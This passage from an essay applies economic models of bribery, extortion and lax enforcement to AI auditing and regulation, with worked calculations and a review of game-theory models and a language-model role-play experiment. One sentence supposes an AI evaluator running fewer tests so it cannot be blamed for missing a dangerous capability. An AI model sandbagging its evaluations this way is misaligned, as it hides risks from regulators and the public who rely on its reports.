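In the second example, bribes are smaller (λ = 0.3) and framing is rarer (θ = 0.1). Small bribes weaken deterrence more, so stopping them becomes worthwhile. The best reward is $9,600, and the state discovers only 2 percent of bribes and 2 percent of false reports. Bribery ends, but officials can now extort $9,386 from each innocent person they have a chance to frame.

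| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Official's share of the gain (λ) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Framing opportunities per detection (θ) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of detecting a violation | 12% | 11% |
| Best reward | $638 | $9,600 |
| Reward needed to stop bribery | $8,000 | $9,600 |
| Corruption that remains | Bribes of $7,546 | Extortion of $9,386 |

In the second example, the critical gain is about $997 and welfare is about −$123, calculated from Polinsky and Shavell's formulas because they do not give either figure. With no controls and the same detection rate, the critical gain would have been only $297. Extortion does little harm overall because an innocent person has only a 1.1 percent chance of facing it.

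AI auditing is probably closer to the second example, because a developer can offer inexpensive favours and has the lawyers to contest a false report. That is an argument for strong rewards. But the example also assumes that an official can pay a fine as large as the violator's, and no individual AI auditor could.

### How a small increase can make things worse

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state decides how many violations officials detect. In Mookherjee and Png's *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (1995), as Bardhan explains it, an inspector instead chooses how much effort to put into monitoring a factory, and the factory chooses how much to pollute. If the inspector finds pollution, the two may bargain over a bribe for reporting less of it. The regulator can pay the inspector a commission on fines, and can penalise the inspector for taking a bribe and the factory for paying one.

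If bribery is already going on, a small increase in the inspector's commission or penalty may only increase the bribe. The inspector gives up or risks more by keeping quiet, and asks the factory to make up the difference. The factory agrees as long as the bribe is still less than the fine. The bribery stops only when the increase is large enough that the inspector demands more than the factory will pay.

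Polinsky and Shavell's formulas show the same pattern. With all fines at $10,000, a 10 percent chance of discovering a bribe and λ at 0.7, the bribe is $7,333 without a reward. A reward of $4,000 raises it to $8,667, and a reward of $8,000 ends bribery. A government that tried the $4,000 reward and measured only the size of bribes might conclude that rewards had failed and withdraw them.

The larger bribe makes pollution more expensive for the factory and gives the inspector more reason to look for it. In Mookherjee and Png's model, a small increase in the commission therefore reduces pollution, even though the factory pays more in bribes.

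Raising the penalty for inspectors who take bribes can increase pollution. If the inspector's fine in the same calculation rises from $10,000 to $20,000, with no reward, the bribe rises from $7,333 to $7,667. But the inspector's expected gain from catching a violator, after allowing for the fine, falls from $5,600 to $4,900. Inspectors who earn less from finding pollution put less effort into looking for it, so the factory is less likely to be caught. An AI evaluator facing heavy penalties could likewise run fewer tests, since it can't be accused of concealing a dangerous ability that it never looked for.

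Bardhan points out that the regulator can reduce bribes by raising the factory's penalty and lowering the inspector's, although governments typically punish the person who takes a bribe more severely than the person who pays it.

Mookherjee and Png conclude that society should eliminate bribery. Bribes do motivate the inspector in their model to work, but inefficiently, because the factory pays less than the fine. A large enough commission can motivate the inspector while the factory still pays in full. According to Polinsky and Shavell, this conclusion depends on Mookherjee and Png's assumption that fines have no upper limit. The inspector in the model also never reports pollution that did not happen, so the commission creates no risk of framing.

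### The collusion-proofness principle

Tirole's model of a principal, a supervisor and an agent offers a more general argument for eliminating secret deals, known as the collusion-proofness principle. Suppose that under some contract the auditor would hide a breach in return for $1 million from the developer. The public can foresee this and offer the auditor $1 million for reporting the breach. The auditor is no worse off, and the public gets information for its money that it would otherwise not have received. The public can therefore achieve any result without collusion that it could achieve under a contract that leads to collusion. To find the best contract, it needs to consider only collusion-proof ones, under which even a self-interested auditor does better by reporting truthfully.

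Under the principle, truthful reports can still be expensive, because the public has to match the developer's offer. The public may prefer to reduce what the developer would gain from a false report, for instance by giving the auditor less discretion.

The principle also assumes that officials cannot fabricate evidence. Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it, so a reward creates no false reports. Polinsky and Shavell's officials can invent violations, which is why the best policy in their first example leaves bribery in place. The principle also requires the public to know roughly what silence is worth to the two parties, and when an AI model is released, the developer knows that value much better than any government does. Collusion can also survive without an enforceable deal if the parties rely on repeated business, as when Acemoglu's auditor conceals information to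 keep a client.

### Who checks the checkers

All these penalties require someone to discover the bribe, and that person could take a bribe too. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that the enforcers who look for bribery cannot be bribed, and refer to Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992) for the case where they can.

Suppose the investigators in the $10,000 example will keep quiet for a bribe worth 70 percent of the bribery fine. The expected penalty for bribery falls from $2,000 to $1,400, and the reward needed to stop it rises from $8,000 to $8,600. If they settle for 10 percent, the reward has to be $9,800. A second team could watch the first, but someone would have to watch the second team too. Aidt cites research by Laffont and N'Guessan (1999) in which hiring more monitors can increase corruption, because the monitors are also corruptible.

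A reward equal to the entire fine would avoid this problem for bribery, because it works even if nobody discovers a bribe. But it makes false reports very profitable, so the state needs trustworthy people to check the reports. It also needs a court or agency that will impose the fine and pay the reward. Good incentives can therefore reduce the number of people who have to be honest, but some decisions still depend on someone the developer has not influenced.

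Victims of corruption can do some of the checking. Aidt describes Mookherjee and Png (1992), in which waiting for victims' complaints is often cheaper for a government than running random checks. Relying on complaints works better against extortion than against bribery. A developer has good reason to complain if an auditor threatens it with a false report. But if the developer bribes the auditor to pass an unsafe model, both want to keep the bribe secret, and the people the model puts at risk don't know there is anything to complain about.

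## When leaving some violations or bribes unpunished is optimal

Catching violators costs money, and so does keeping officials honest. Several economists have concluded that a sensible state would leave some violations, and even some bribes, unpunished. Their reasons are strong when the harm is small, but most weaken as the harm grows.

### Violations that cost too much to stop

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". If deterrence were the only aim, he pointed out, the state could convict nearly every offender and set punishments above any possible gain. Hardly anyone would then break the law, but the police, courts and prisons might cost more than the crimes they prevented. Becker therefore wants the state to minimise the total loss:

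L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, and D(O) is the damage they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishing them, where b is society's loss for each dollar of punishment. For a fine, b is about zero because the money only changes hands. For prison, b is more than one because the prisoner loses freedom and earnings and the public also pays for the guards. Blocking an AI model resembles prison in this respect, because nobody receives the money that the developer loses and its customers go without the product.

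Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, gives the resulting rule: a state should stop adding enforcement when another dollar of it would prevent less than a dollar of damage. He applies this to the US Secret Service, which spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget in 1967 on suppressing counterfeit money, while the public lost only about $1.7 million to counterfeits that year. The spending was not necessarily wasteful, because the losses might have been far larger without the Secret Service. Judging it requires estimating whether spending one more dollar, or one dollar less, would change the losses by more than a dollar.

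Stigler expects states to come close to complete enforcement only for "crimes of enormous importance". He mentions the determined and successful pursuit of Martin Luther King's assassin, which suggests to him that few offenders would escape if the police spent enough. Releasing an AI model that could help kill thousands of people would presumably count as enormously important, so Stigler's argument for partial enforcement would not justify leaving that violation undeterred.

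Becker and Stigler disagree about whether an offender's gain should count as a benefit to society. Becker subtracts it from the harm. Stigler asks what evidence there is that society places any value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime.

Whether violators' gains count determines how many violations should be tolerated in Polinsky and Shavell's example, where each violation does $1,500 of harm. They count the gains, as Becker does, and with honest officials 45 percent of people break the rule under the best policy. If the gains did not count, the best policy would be to deter everyone, as it would be for any harm above $800.

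A developer's profit from an early release is harder to dismiss than an arsonist's satisfaction, because customers pay for the model and presumably find it useful. But some of that profit may come from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival. Society gains little when they switch, so counting the whole profit as a benefit would overstate the value of early release.

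### Bribes that cost too much to stop

A state that wants to deter a violation may find it too expensive to stop officials from taking bribes. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, model a principal who relies on an auditor's report about a manager. The principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To stop collusion, it has to reward auditors for refusing bribes, and honest auditors collect the reward even though they would have refused anyway. If the principal allows collusion instead, it avoids paying these rewards, but dishonest auditors let some managers escape punishment.

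Suppose a government employs 100 auditors. Ninety would never take a bribe, and a salary premium of $1 million each would keep the other ten honest. The government would have to pay the premium to all 100, so it would spend $10 million for each auditor whose behaviour changes. If it paid no premium, a violator would still have a 90 percent chance of being assigned an honest auditor.

Kofman and Lawarree also find that allowing collusion is always best when the punishment is high enough. A high punishment can deter violations even when few auditors are honest. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million from a violation that auditors always detect. Ignoring the cost of the bribe, a fine of $55 million deters the violation only if at least 91 percent of auditors are honest, while a fine of $500 million deters it if just 10 percent are. The larger fine also makes bribery more expensive to stop,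 because the reward for refusing a bribe has to rise with the fine.

This argument holds only if auditors are chosen at random. A developer that can pick its own auditor has to find only one of the ten dishonest ones, and the honesty of the other 90 does not protect the public. The argument also holds only if the state really will send auditors. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study a principal that cannot commit to auditing in advance. They find that if the auditor's independence is easy to compromise, the auditor can be completely useless to such a principal, even with very stiff penalties for fraud.

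### Why bribery may be tolerable and extortion is not

*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) gives a different reason for tolerating bribes, which applies even when every supervisor is corrupt. In its model, an employer wants a worker to make an effort. High output proves that he did, but low output might be bad luck, so the employer sends a supervisor to find out. She either learns the truth or finds nothing conclusive. She can hide evidence on her own, but she can invent it only with the worker's help, as a police officer and a drunk driver could by swapping a blood sample together.

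If the supervisor finds nothing conclusive, she and the worker can forge proof of effort and share his higher wage. The employer could prevent this by rewarding her for admitting that she found nothing. But then she would also profit from claiming she found nothing when she has real proof that he worked, and she could extort him by threatening to hide that proof unless he pays her.

To prevent both bribery and extortion, the employer has to pay the worker as much after an inconclusive report as after a good one. Motivating him then becomes expensive, because a worker who shirks will collect that wage whenever the supervisor finds nothing. Khalil and colleagues show that it is cheaper to let the supervisor forge a good report in return for a bribe. A worker without proof then receives the higher wage but has to give part of it to the supervisor, so he still ends up with less than a worker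 with real proof. The bribe creates a difference in pay that the employer could not create directly. Extortion weakens the incentive to work because it takes money from workers who did what the employer wanted, so the best contract never allows it.

Polinsky and Shavell allow extortion in their second example. Khalil and colleagues explain that the two models are very different. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the state has outside enforcers who cannot be corrupted, and it can ignore extortion when officials rarely get a chance to frame anyone.

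AI tests often give inconclusive results, and a developer could help a friendly evaluator turn such a result into a pass, for instance by suggesting easier tasks. The case for tolerating this is much weaker than in the workplace model, where the report only determines how much the worker earns and the goods have already been made. If an AI evaluator's report determines whether a model goes on sale, a forged pass can directly endanger people.

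The argument also holds only if the bribe is expensive for the person who pays it. It fails if the worker has all the bargaining power, because he then pays only a small bribe and keeps nearly his whole wage. An AI developer that can buy a favourable report with inexpensive favours is in almost the same position as that worker.

Tolerating bribery is also unnecessary when nobody can forge the evidence. If the supervisor and worker could conceal evidence but not forge it, the employer would not need to pay for inconclusive reports, and the supervisor would gain nothing by threatening to hide good news. Khalil and colleagues suggest that cameras in patrol cars and at traffic lights may reduce police corruption for this reason. Complete test logs that neither the developer nor the evaluator could alter might likewise reduce corruption in AI evaluation.

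### Letting the violator confess

Mookherjee and Png's case against tolerating bribery depends on fines being unlimited. Khalil and colleagues even cite Mookherjee and Png's paper as showing that bribery can continue when nobody can observe how hard an inspector works.

*Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo, 2017) models an official who grants or refuses permits for an activity that harms other people unless businesses follow certain rules. After checking a business, he may sell it a permit even though it broke the rules (bribery), or demand money from it even though it followed them (extortion). The government rarely catches him and can impose only weak penalties. If it rewards him for refusing permits, he will refuse them to everyone who does not pay. Without further information, the government therefore has to tolerate bribery to prevent extortion.

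Angelucci and Russo solve this by letting businesses report their own violations before the official decides. A business that confesses does not get the permit but may receive a small payment. The official gets a bonus if the business confesses. If it does not, he gets the same pay whether he grants or refuses the permit.

A business that broke the rules cannot profitably bribe the official, because his bonus for a confession is larger than any bribe it would pay. Once it knows he will refuse the permit, it might as well confess. A business that followed the rules can reject a demand for money and keep quiet. The official then gains nothing by refusing the permit, and even a small risk of punishment will make him grant it. The government does not have to check whether the confessions are true.

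Some British towns have used a similar method for parking fines. They paid private enforcement companies a bonus for tickets that drivers did not contest, and drivers who settled early often received a discount.

Angelucci and Russo find the scheme worthwhile only if the bonuses cost little compared with the harm the scheme prevents. Some businesses will still break the rules, hoping the official does not notice, and the government has to pay a bonus whenever one of them is found out and confesses.

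An AI developer that stood to gain $400 million by releasing a model early might pay close to that much for a false pass, so the auditor's bonus would have to be about as large. It could not be much larger, because a developer that had followed the rules might then profit by falsely confessing to a violation and sharing the bonus with the auditor.

The scheme also assumes that the business knows whether it complied. A developer knows whether it ran a required test or installed a required safeguard, but it may not know whether its model has a dangerous ability. Confession therefore suits procedural duties better than a general duty not to release dangerous models.

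### What happens as the harm grows

Polinsky and Shavell give results only for a harm of $1,500 per violation, but their formulas also work for other levels of harm. The following calculations keep the $10,000 fine, the gains of up to $2,000 and the cost of detection, and change only the harm, h.

With honest officials, the best detection rate is h/14,000, where h is the harm in dollars, and it reaches 20 percent when the harm is $2,800. At that rate the expected fine is $2,000, so nobody breaks the rule, and detection costs $400 per person. If officials take bribes and the state does nothing about it, deterring everyone requires a detection rate of 41 percent and costs about $1,670 per person. That is worthwhile only when the harm reaches about $5,330.

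| Harm per violation | Best detection rate with honest officials | Best detection rate with bribery | Gain per person from removing corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1% | 2% | $3 |
| $1,500 | 11% | 11% | $191 |
| $2,800 | 20% | 21% | $665 |
| $5,330 or more | 20% | 41% | $1,270 |

Up to a harm of $2,800, the cost of corruption rises with the square of the harm, so doubling the harm quadruples the cost. For a violation that does $200 of harm, a state would gain almost nothing by replacing corrupt officials with honest ones. When the harm is between $2,800 and $5,330, honest officials would deter everyone, but a state with corrupt officials would do best to let some violations happen.

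Once the harm from each violation exceeds $5,330, the cost of corruption stops growing. Even if each violation did $1 million of harm, a state with corrupt officials could deter everyone by spending $1,670 per person, compared with $400 if its officials were honest. In this example, then, honest officials make deterrence cheaper but are not indispensable, even when the harm is very large.

Penalties for bribery and rewards for reporting reduce the cost of corruption further. Under the best combination of the two, deterring everyone costs about $567 per person and is worthwhile once the harm reaches about $2,900. Officials would still accept a bribe under this policy, but nobody needs to offer one because nobody breaks the rule. For about $572 per person, the state could deter everyone and remove all incentives for bribery and extortion. Tolerating some corruption therefore saves only about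 $4 per person, compared with about $95 when the harm is $1,500.

But the state would have to discover about 27 percent of bribes and 23 percent of false reports. That would be difficult in AI auditing, where the inducements are often legal favours. Officials would still have to be able to pay the same fines as violators.

### Assumptions that fail for AI

Extra detection can make up for corruption in the example because the fine is five times the largest possible gain. If the fine were only $3,000, honest officials could still deter everyone by detecting two thirds of violations, at a cost of about $4,400 per person. But if officials took bribes, the expected cost of breaking the rule would never exceed $1,470, even if they detected every violation, so about a quarter of people would still gain by breaking it. At a harm of $1 million per violation, corruption would cost about $270,000 per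 person, and more if the harm were greater.

The hypothetical AI developer that stood to gain $400 million is in this position, because the European Union's highest fine would deter it only if the auditor were honest. The developer compares the fine with its own gain, so the fine can deter it even when the harm is larger than the fine. But if deterrence fails, the fine will not cover the victims' losses.

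Catastrophic harm is also hard to undo. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the state reverses a bribe when it discovers one and refunds innocent people who were framed. A government could also order a developer to withdraw a dangerous AI model, but if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people will have copies.

Irreversible harm also makes Stigler's rule difficult to apply. The Secret Service could see each year's counterfeiting losses and adjust its spending. A regulator trying to prevent an AI catastrophe will usually see none, whether its budget is generous or far too small. If it learns from a catastrophe that it spent too little, it may be too late to correct the mistake.

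The models also describe large populations, in which chance evens out. If the police have an 11 percent chance of detecting each of a million violations, they will detect close to 110,000. But only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. If five of them each broke a rule and the state had the same chance of detecting each violation, there would be a 56 percent chance that it detected none. However, a state can examine every major release by so few companies, while it could never examine every car journey. The high cost of complete enforcement, which is the main reason for tolerating violations, may therefore be much less of an obstacle for AI.

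Finally, the models add up the harm from separate violations, so each additional bribe adds a little more. With AI, a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are 20 audits, each with an independent 5 percent chance that the developer buys a false report. The chance that it buys at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

If 20 independent audits each had a 5 percent chance of producing a false report, and each false report caused one twentieth of the worst possible harm, the expected loss would be 5 percent of that harm. If a single false report were enough to cause all of it, the expected loss would be 64 percent. Keeping the chance of even one false report below 5 percent would require reducing the chance for each audit to about 1 in 390. A level of corruption that seems tolerable for building permits can therefore be far too high for catastrophic risks.

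These figures overstate the danger if most false reports hide nothing serious. If only one in ten led to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe over 20 audits would be about 10 percent. That is still a very high risk to accept in order to save on auditors' pay.

### Where tolerance makes sense

Strict enforcement also harms innocent people. Stigler warns that agencies tend to ignore the harm they do to the people they regulate, and that an agency with no limits on charging the innocent could easily catch most of the guilty. In price-fixing cases, prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake useful competition for collusion, so Block and Sidak argue in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* against threatening companies with enormous penalties that the state would almost never impose.

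AI evaluators can also delay safe models by mistake. Suppose a strict system delays nine safe models for every dangerous one it stops, and each delay costs $400 million. The system is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous model prevents more than $3.6 billion of expected harm. A rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons might easily justify such a system, but a rule against occasional offensive answers probably would not.

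Some rules may also do less good than lawmakers hoped. AI testing is still immature, and a law might require a test that turns out to measure nothing important. Breaking such a rule does little harm, so the state should spend little to enforce it. Stigler observes that the public sometimes doesn't want full enforcement, as with drinking or speeding, and that a legislature can cut an agency's budget more easily than it can change the law. But he notes that regulated businesses lobby to limit these budgets, so weak enforcement is not proof that the public wanted it.

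Bribery is a poor way to correct a bad rule. The developers that escape the rule will be those with the most to offer an auditor, and the same auditor may overlook violations of good rules. If a rule is not worth enforcing, it is better for the legislature to repeal it or for the regulator to announce that it has other priorities.

Leaving violations unpunished is easiest to defend when the duties are minor. Stigler's list of American economic offences includes exporting grapes in the wrong baskets, which carried a maximum fine of $25. AI laws also contain duties whose breach may do little harm, such as publishing a document by a certain date. A state would waste money by paying auditors a large premium to keep them from overlooking a document that was a week late.

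Another reason to punish minor violations lightly is to deter serious ones. Stigler points out that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, or people who have broken a minor rule have no reason to stop there. If the law caps fines for AI developers, the state can preserve this difference only by keeping fines for minor violations low.

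## Models of AI regulators and auditors who pursue their own gain

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have built models of AI regulators and auditors. In most of these models, officials are lenient to save themselves the effort of checking, rather than to sell favourable reports, and developers take advantage of this. These models therefore explain when a self-interested official would enforce a rule, but not when the official would refuse a bribe.

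Most of them use evolutionary game theory, a method for predicting which behaviour will spread through a population. Each member follows a simple strategy, such as checking carefully or not checking, and earns a payoff that depends on what the others do. From time to time, members compare their earnings with someone else's and tend to copy whoever earns more. In a very large population, the share z of careful auditors changes at the rate

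dz/dt = z(1 − z) × (payoff from being careful − payoff from being careless)

If careless auditors earn more, carelessness spreads, even if no auditor has worked out that carelessness is the best strategy. Models of smaller populations add chance and occasional experiments with other strategies, so a strategy everyone has abandoned can return.

### Why bounties fail in an AI race

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which the government licenses private auditors and requires every AI company to use one. Two companies race to bring a new capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety work is 1.5 times as fast but has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. The companies would do better as a group if both did the safety work, but each skips it for fear of losing the race.

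An auditor can pay for good testing or save the money. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a careless one never does. A company that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide how to behave.

Careful auditing costs 1 unit more than careless auditing, and the government has 1.2 units to spend per company. It could pay this as a bounty when the auditor catches an unsafe company. Alternatively, it could pay every auditor and take the money back from any that let an unsafe company through, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. Their formulas give the auditor these profits:

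| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant payment, careful auditor | Vigilant payment, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies that can see what their auditor is doing will adapt to it. Under a bounty, a careful auditor deters companies from unsafe behavior and then has nobody to catch, so a larger bounty doesn't help. In the simulations, auditors learn not to invest and companies remain unsafe.

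The vigilant payment rewards the auditor for deterrence. A careful auditor keeps the money when companies behave well, and a careless one loses it when they don't. The payment doesn't make every auditor careful, because if companies come to behave safely whatever the auditor does, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. Auditors then become careless, and unsafe companies return.

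Bova and colleagues add that bounties tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate violations, which is the problem of framing again. They also warn that a reputation for catching violations can act as a bounty if it brings an auditor more work.

Their result is about making auditors invest in testing, not making them refuse bribes, so a government might need both a vigilant payment and a reward for reporting.

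### The government has to find what the auditor missed

A vigilant payment works only if it is large enough. Let S be the payment, k the extra cost of careful auditing, and a the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company anyway. Bova and colleagues find that auditors who expect companies to adapt will choose to be careful if

S > k/(1 − a²)

The chance is squared because the auditor has to catch both racing companies to keep the payment. If k is 1 and a is 0, any payment above 1 is enough.

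This formula assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. If it finds out only with probability d, a careless auditor often keeps the money, and the condition becomes

S > k/(d(1 − a²))

If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the payment has to be ten times the cost of careful auditing. The salary needed to make an official refuse a bribe rises in much the same way as discovery becomes less likely. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that understands the newest AI systems and can monitor companies independently. But a government with that ability has less need of private auditors.

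They do not model capture, but they acknowledge that it could defeat the scheme. They write that if the prize for being first is large, companies' rewards to auditors "may overpower any incentives the government might offer". Adding a bribe to the formula shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a company pays an auditor b to remain careless, and the auditor keeps the bribe even if the government takes back its payment. With a at zero, the government then has to pay more than (k + b)/d. At a 50 percent chance of discovery, it has to pay just over 2 without a bribe, but just over 42 if the bribe is 20. In the model the race is worth 100 for each period it lasts, so a company could easily afford the bribe.

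Bova and colleagues expect a market of many auditors to be harder to capture than a single regulator, because a company would have to collude with most of the auditors it might work with. That holds only if companies cannot choose their auditors, as in this model.

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government that tests companies itself. If the government were equally good at detecting violations, it would deter every company that society wanted to be safe, but it would also slow companies down when the risk was low and society would gain from speed. Private auditors slow these companies down less because they stop investing where they can't deter anyone. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage, but their basic measure of welfare includes only the companies' gains and losses. When they add large harms to the public, excessive regulation is no longer an important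 concern, and higher payments to auditors become worthwhile. The case for leaving testing to a market is therefore weaker for catastrophic risks than their main comparison suggests.

The method is also an imperfect fit for AI. The simulations have 50 auditors and 50 companies, but only a few companies develop the most capable models. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large companies may plan ahead instead of copying successful rivals.

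### Regulators who would rather not check

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the race and adds users, who decide whether to adopt an AI system. Developers choose whether to make the system safe, and regulators choose whether to be strict or lenient. A regulator receives funding only when users adopt the system, as might happen if its funding came from a tax on AI products.

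In the low-cost example, the regulator's funding is 4, checking a developer costs 0.5, and punishing one costs another 0.5. A developer earns 4 from a sale, saves 0.5 by skipping safety work, and loses 1.5 if a strict regulator punishes it.

A lenient regulator receives the same funding as a strict one and avoids the costs of being strict, so it always earns more. No fine or other punishment for developers is heavy enough to change this, because the regulator gains nothing by imposing it. Much of the earlier theory, by contrast, is about how large a fine has to be.

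Alalawi and colleagues then reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If all users adopt the technology, a strict regulator earns more than a lenient one by

(share of developers that are unsafe) × (reward − 0.5) − 0.5

With a reward of 2, regulators gain from being strict only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators are strict. This produces a cycle. Strict regulators lead developers to be safe, regulators then relax because few unsafe developers are left to catch, and unsafe developers return until regulators gain from being strict again. The reward is a bounty, and it creates the problem Bova and colleagues describe even though developers in this model cannot see in advance how strict the regulator is.

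The cycle also depends on users adopting AI even though some of it is unsafe. In the simulations with 100 members in each group, users never adopt the technology if an unsafe system would leave them worse off than having none. Regulators then have no funding to protect and nothing to gain from enforcement.

The cycle can end if users know regulators' reputations. Suppose users adopt AI only if they know its regulator is strict. A lenient regulator then loses its funding of 4, while a strict one keeps it and pays 0.5 for checking. The strict regulator ends up 3.5 ahead even when every developer is safe, so regulators stay strict.

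This works only if checking costs less than the funding it protects. When Alalawi and colleagues raise the cost of checking from 0.5 to 5, a strict regulator overseeing safe developers loses 1, and reputation no longer sustains enforcement. They think high costs are plausible for the most advanced AI, because testing needs expensive computers and experts whom the developers also want to hire. They suggest that governments build their own capacity and subsidise promising evaluators.

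Users would also have to know which regulators are strict, and this is difficult when even experts disagree about what a test result means. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that evaluators register their planned tests in advance and that academics and commentators help the public judge them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds the media to the model as a fourth group, which can investigate developers and monitor regulators.

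Funding that depends on adoption could become an inducement, because a regulator that loses money when users lose confidence has a reason to hide bad news about the systems it oversees. In the model, the regulator cannot hide bad news because users see its true reputation.

### What changes when the developer can pay

Alalawi and colleagues' figures can be used to calculate the effect of a bribe. Suppose all users adopt the technology, whatever the regulator's reputation, and the reward for catching an unsafe developer is 1.2. A strict regulator that catches one receives 4 in funding plus the reward, and pays 0.5 for checking and 0.5 for punishment, which leaves 4.2. A lenient regulator earns 4, so the regulator would choose to be strict with an unsafe developer.

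Now let the developer offer 0.3 in return for no inspection. This bribe is an addition to the original model.

| Regulator's choice | Regulator's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Lenient, no bribe | 4 | 4 |
| Lenient, bribe of 0.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

A bribe changes the regulator's best choice from strict to lenient. The developer also does better by bribing the regulator than by making its system safe, which would have earned it 3.5. The threat of inspection is credible because a regulator that receives no bribe earns more by checking.

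This arrangement can last because nobody gains by being the first to stop. A regulator that takes bribes earns 4.3, while a single honest one would earn 4.2. A developer that pays bribes earns 3.7, while a single safe one would earn 3.5, and one that stayed unsafe but refused to pay would earn 2.5. If regulators and developers copy whichever of their peers earns most, they learn to take and pay bribes, even though every regulator would have been strict with an unsafe developer if bribes had been impossible.

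A larger reward can prevent this. At a reward of 1.5 or more, any bribe that satisfies the regulator costs the developer at least as much as making the system safe. At 2.5 or more, the regulator would want a bribe of at least 1.5, which is as much as the punishment for being unsafe, so the developer gains nothing by bribing. Without bribery, a reward of just over 1 was enough to make regulators strict with unsafe developers. But the cycle continues even at the largest of these rewards, because regulators still relax once most developers are safe.

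The rewards in this example are affordable only because safety costs the developer so little. If skipping it saved 10 instead of 0.5, the reward would have to be 11, nearly three times the regulator's total funding, to make bribery as expensive as safety.

A regulator's reputation protects the public against bribery only if taking a bribe damages that reputation. Suppose users again adopt AI only under a strict regulator, but cannot tell that this one took a bribe of 0.3 for not checking the developer. It keeps its funding of 4 and ends up better off than an honest regulator. If there were even a 3 percent chance that users would find out, it would refuse the bribe, because it has so much funding to lose. But if the developer had more at stake and offered 5, the regulator would accept even if it were certain to lose all its funding.

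A short search found no model of AI regulation in which a developer can bribe a regulator, although one may exist. Bova and colleagues recommend adding collusion to models like theirs, and cite *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) as an example to follow. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models competition between an AI system that seeks approval and one that audits itself for harm. It takes the audit mechanism as given, so its results do not apply to auditors' incentives.

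### Language models in the regulator's role

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, developer and regulator in Alalawi and colleagues' game. They described the payoffs in words and used the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, for all three roles. Both models are now well behind the best available.

When users could not see the regulator's reputation, the theory mostly predicted that they would adopt AI anyway, developers would be unsafe and regulators would be lenient. But GPT-4o usually refused to adopt AI when playing a user. When playing a regulator, it was strict more often than the theory predicted, especially when the reward for catching violations was high.

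The two models responded differently when users could see reputations. GPT-4o tended towards adoption, safe development and strict regulation, even when checking cost so much that the theory predicts a breakdown. With Mistral Large, users refused to adopt AI, developers were unsafe and regulators were lenient, even when checking cost little.

Repeating the game for ten rounds changed the results again. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation fell and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also assigned personalities, such as a strict regulator or a cautious developer, in a version where checking reduced payoffs only slightly but unsafe AI harmed users. Most of these games still ended with users not adopting the AI, developers building it unsafely and regulators being lenient.

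Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combine the payoffs with what their training data contain about real regulators and companies. Since two models given identical payoffs behaved so differently, the experiment is weak evidence about how human regulators would act. It is more relevant to investigations that rely on AI agents, such as the one after the Hugging Face attack, because it suggests that the choice of model could affect how strict an agent is. The players could not communicate or offer bribes, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would accept an inducement.

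### When a weak rule is worse than none

In all these models, lenient enforcement fails to improve safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule, meaning a low standard that the regulator enforces strictly, can reduce safety below the level that companies would have chosen without it.

In the model, a general developer builds an AI system and makes it safe up to a point. A specialist company then adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

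Suppose the general developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and revenue and costs both have a coefficient of 1. Without regulation, the general developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds, and requires nothing of the general developer. The general developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 or leave the market, so it can stop spending on safety. The specialist still makes a profit of 0.04 if it meets the requirement alone, so it stays and does the minimum. The general developer's profit rises to 0.2, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

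Without the rule, the general developer could not do this profitably. If it invested nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25, and both would earn less revenue. The legal minimum guarantees that the specialist will make up part of the difference.

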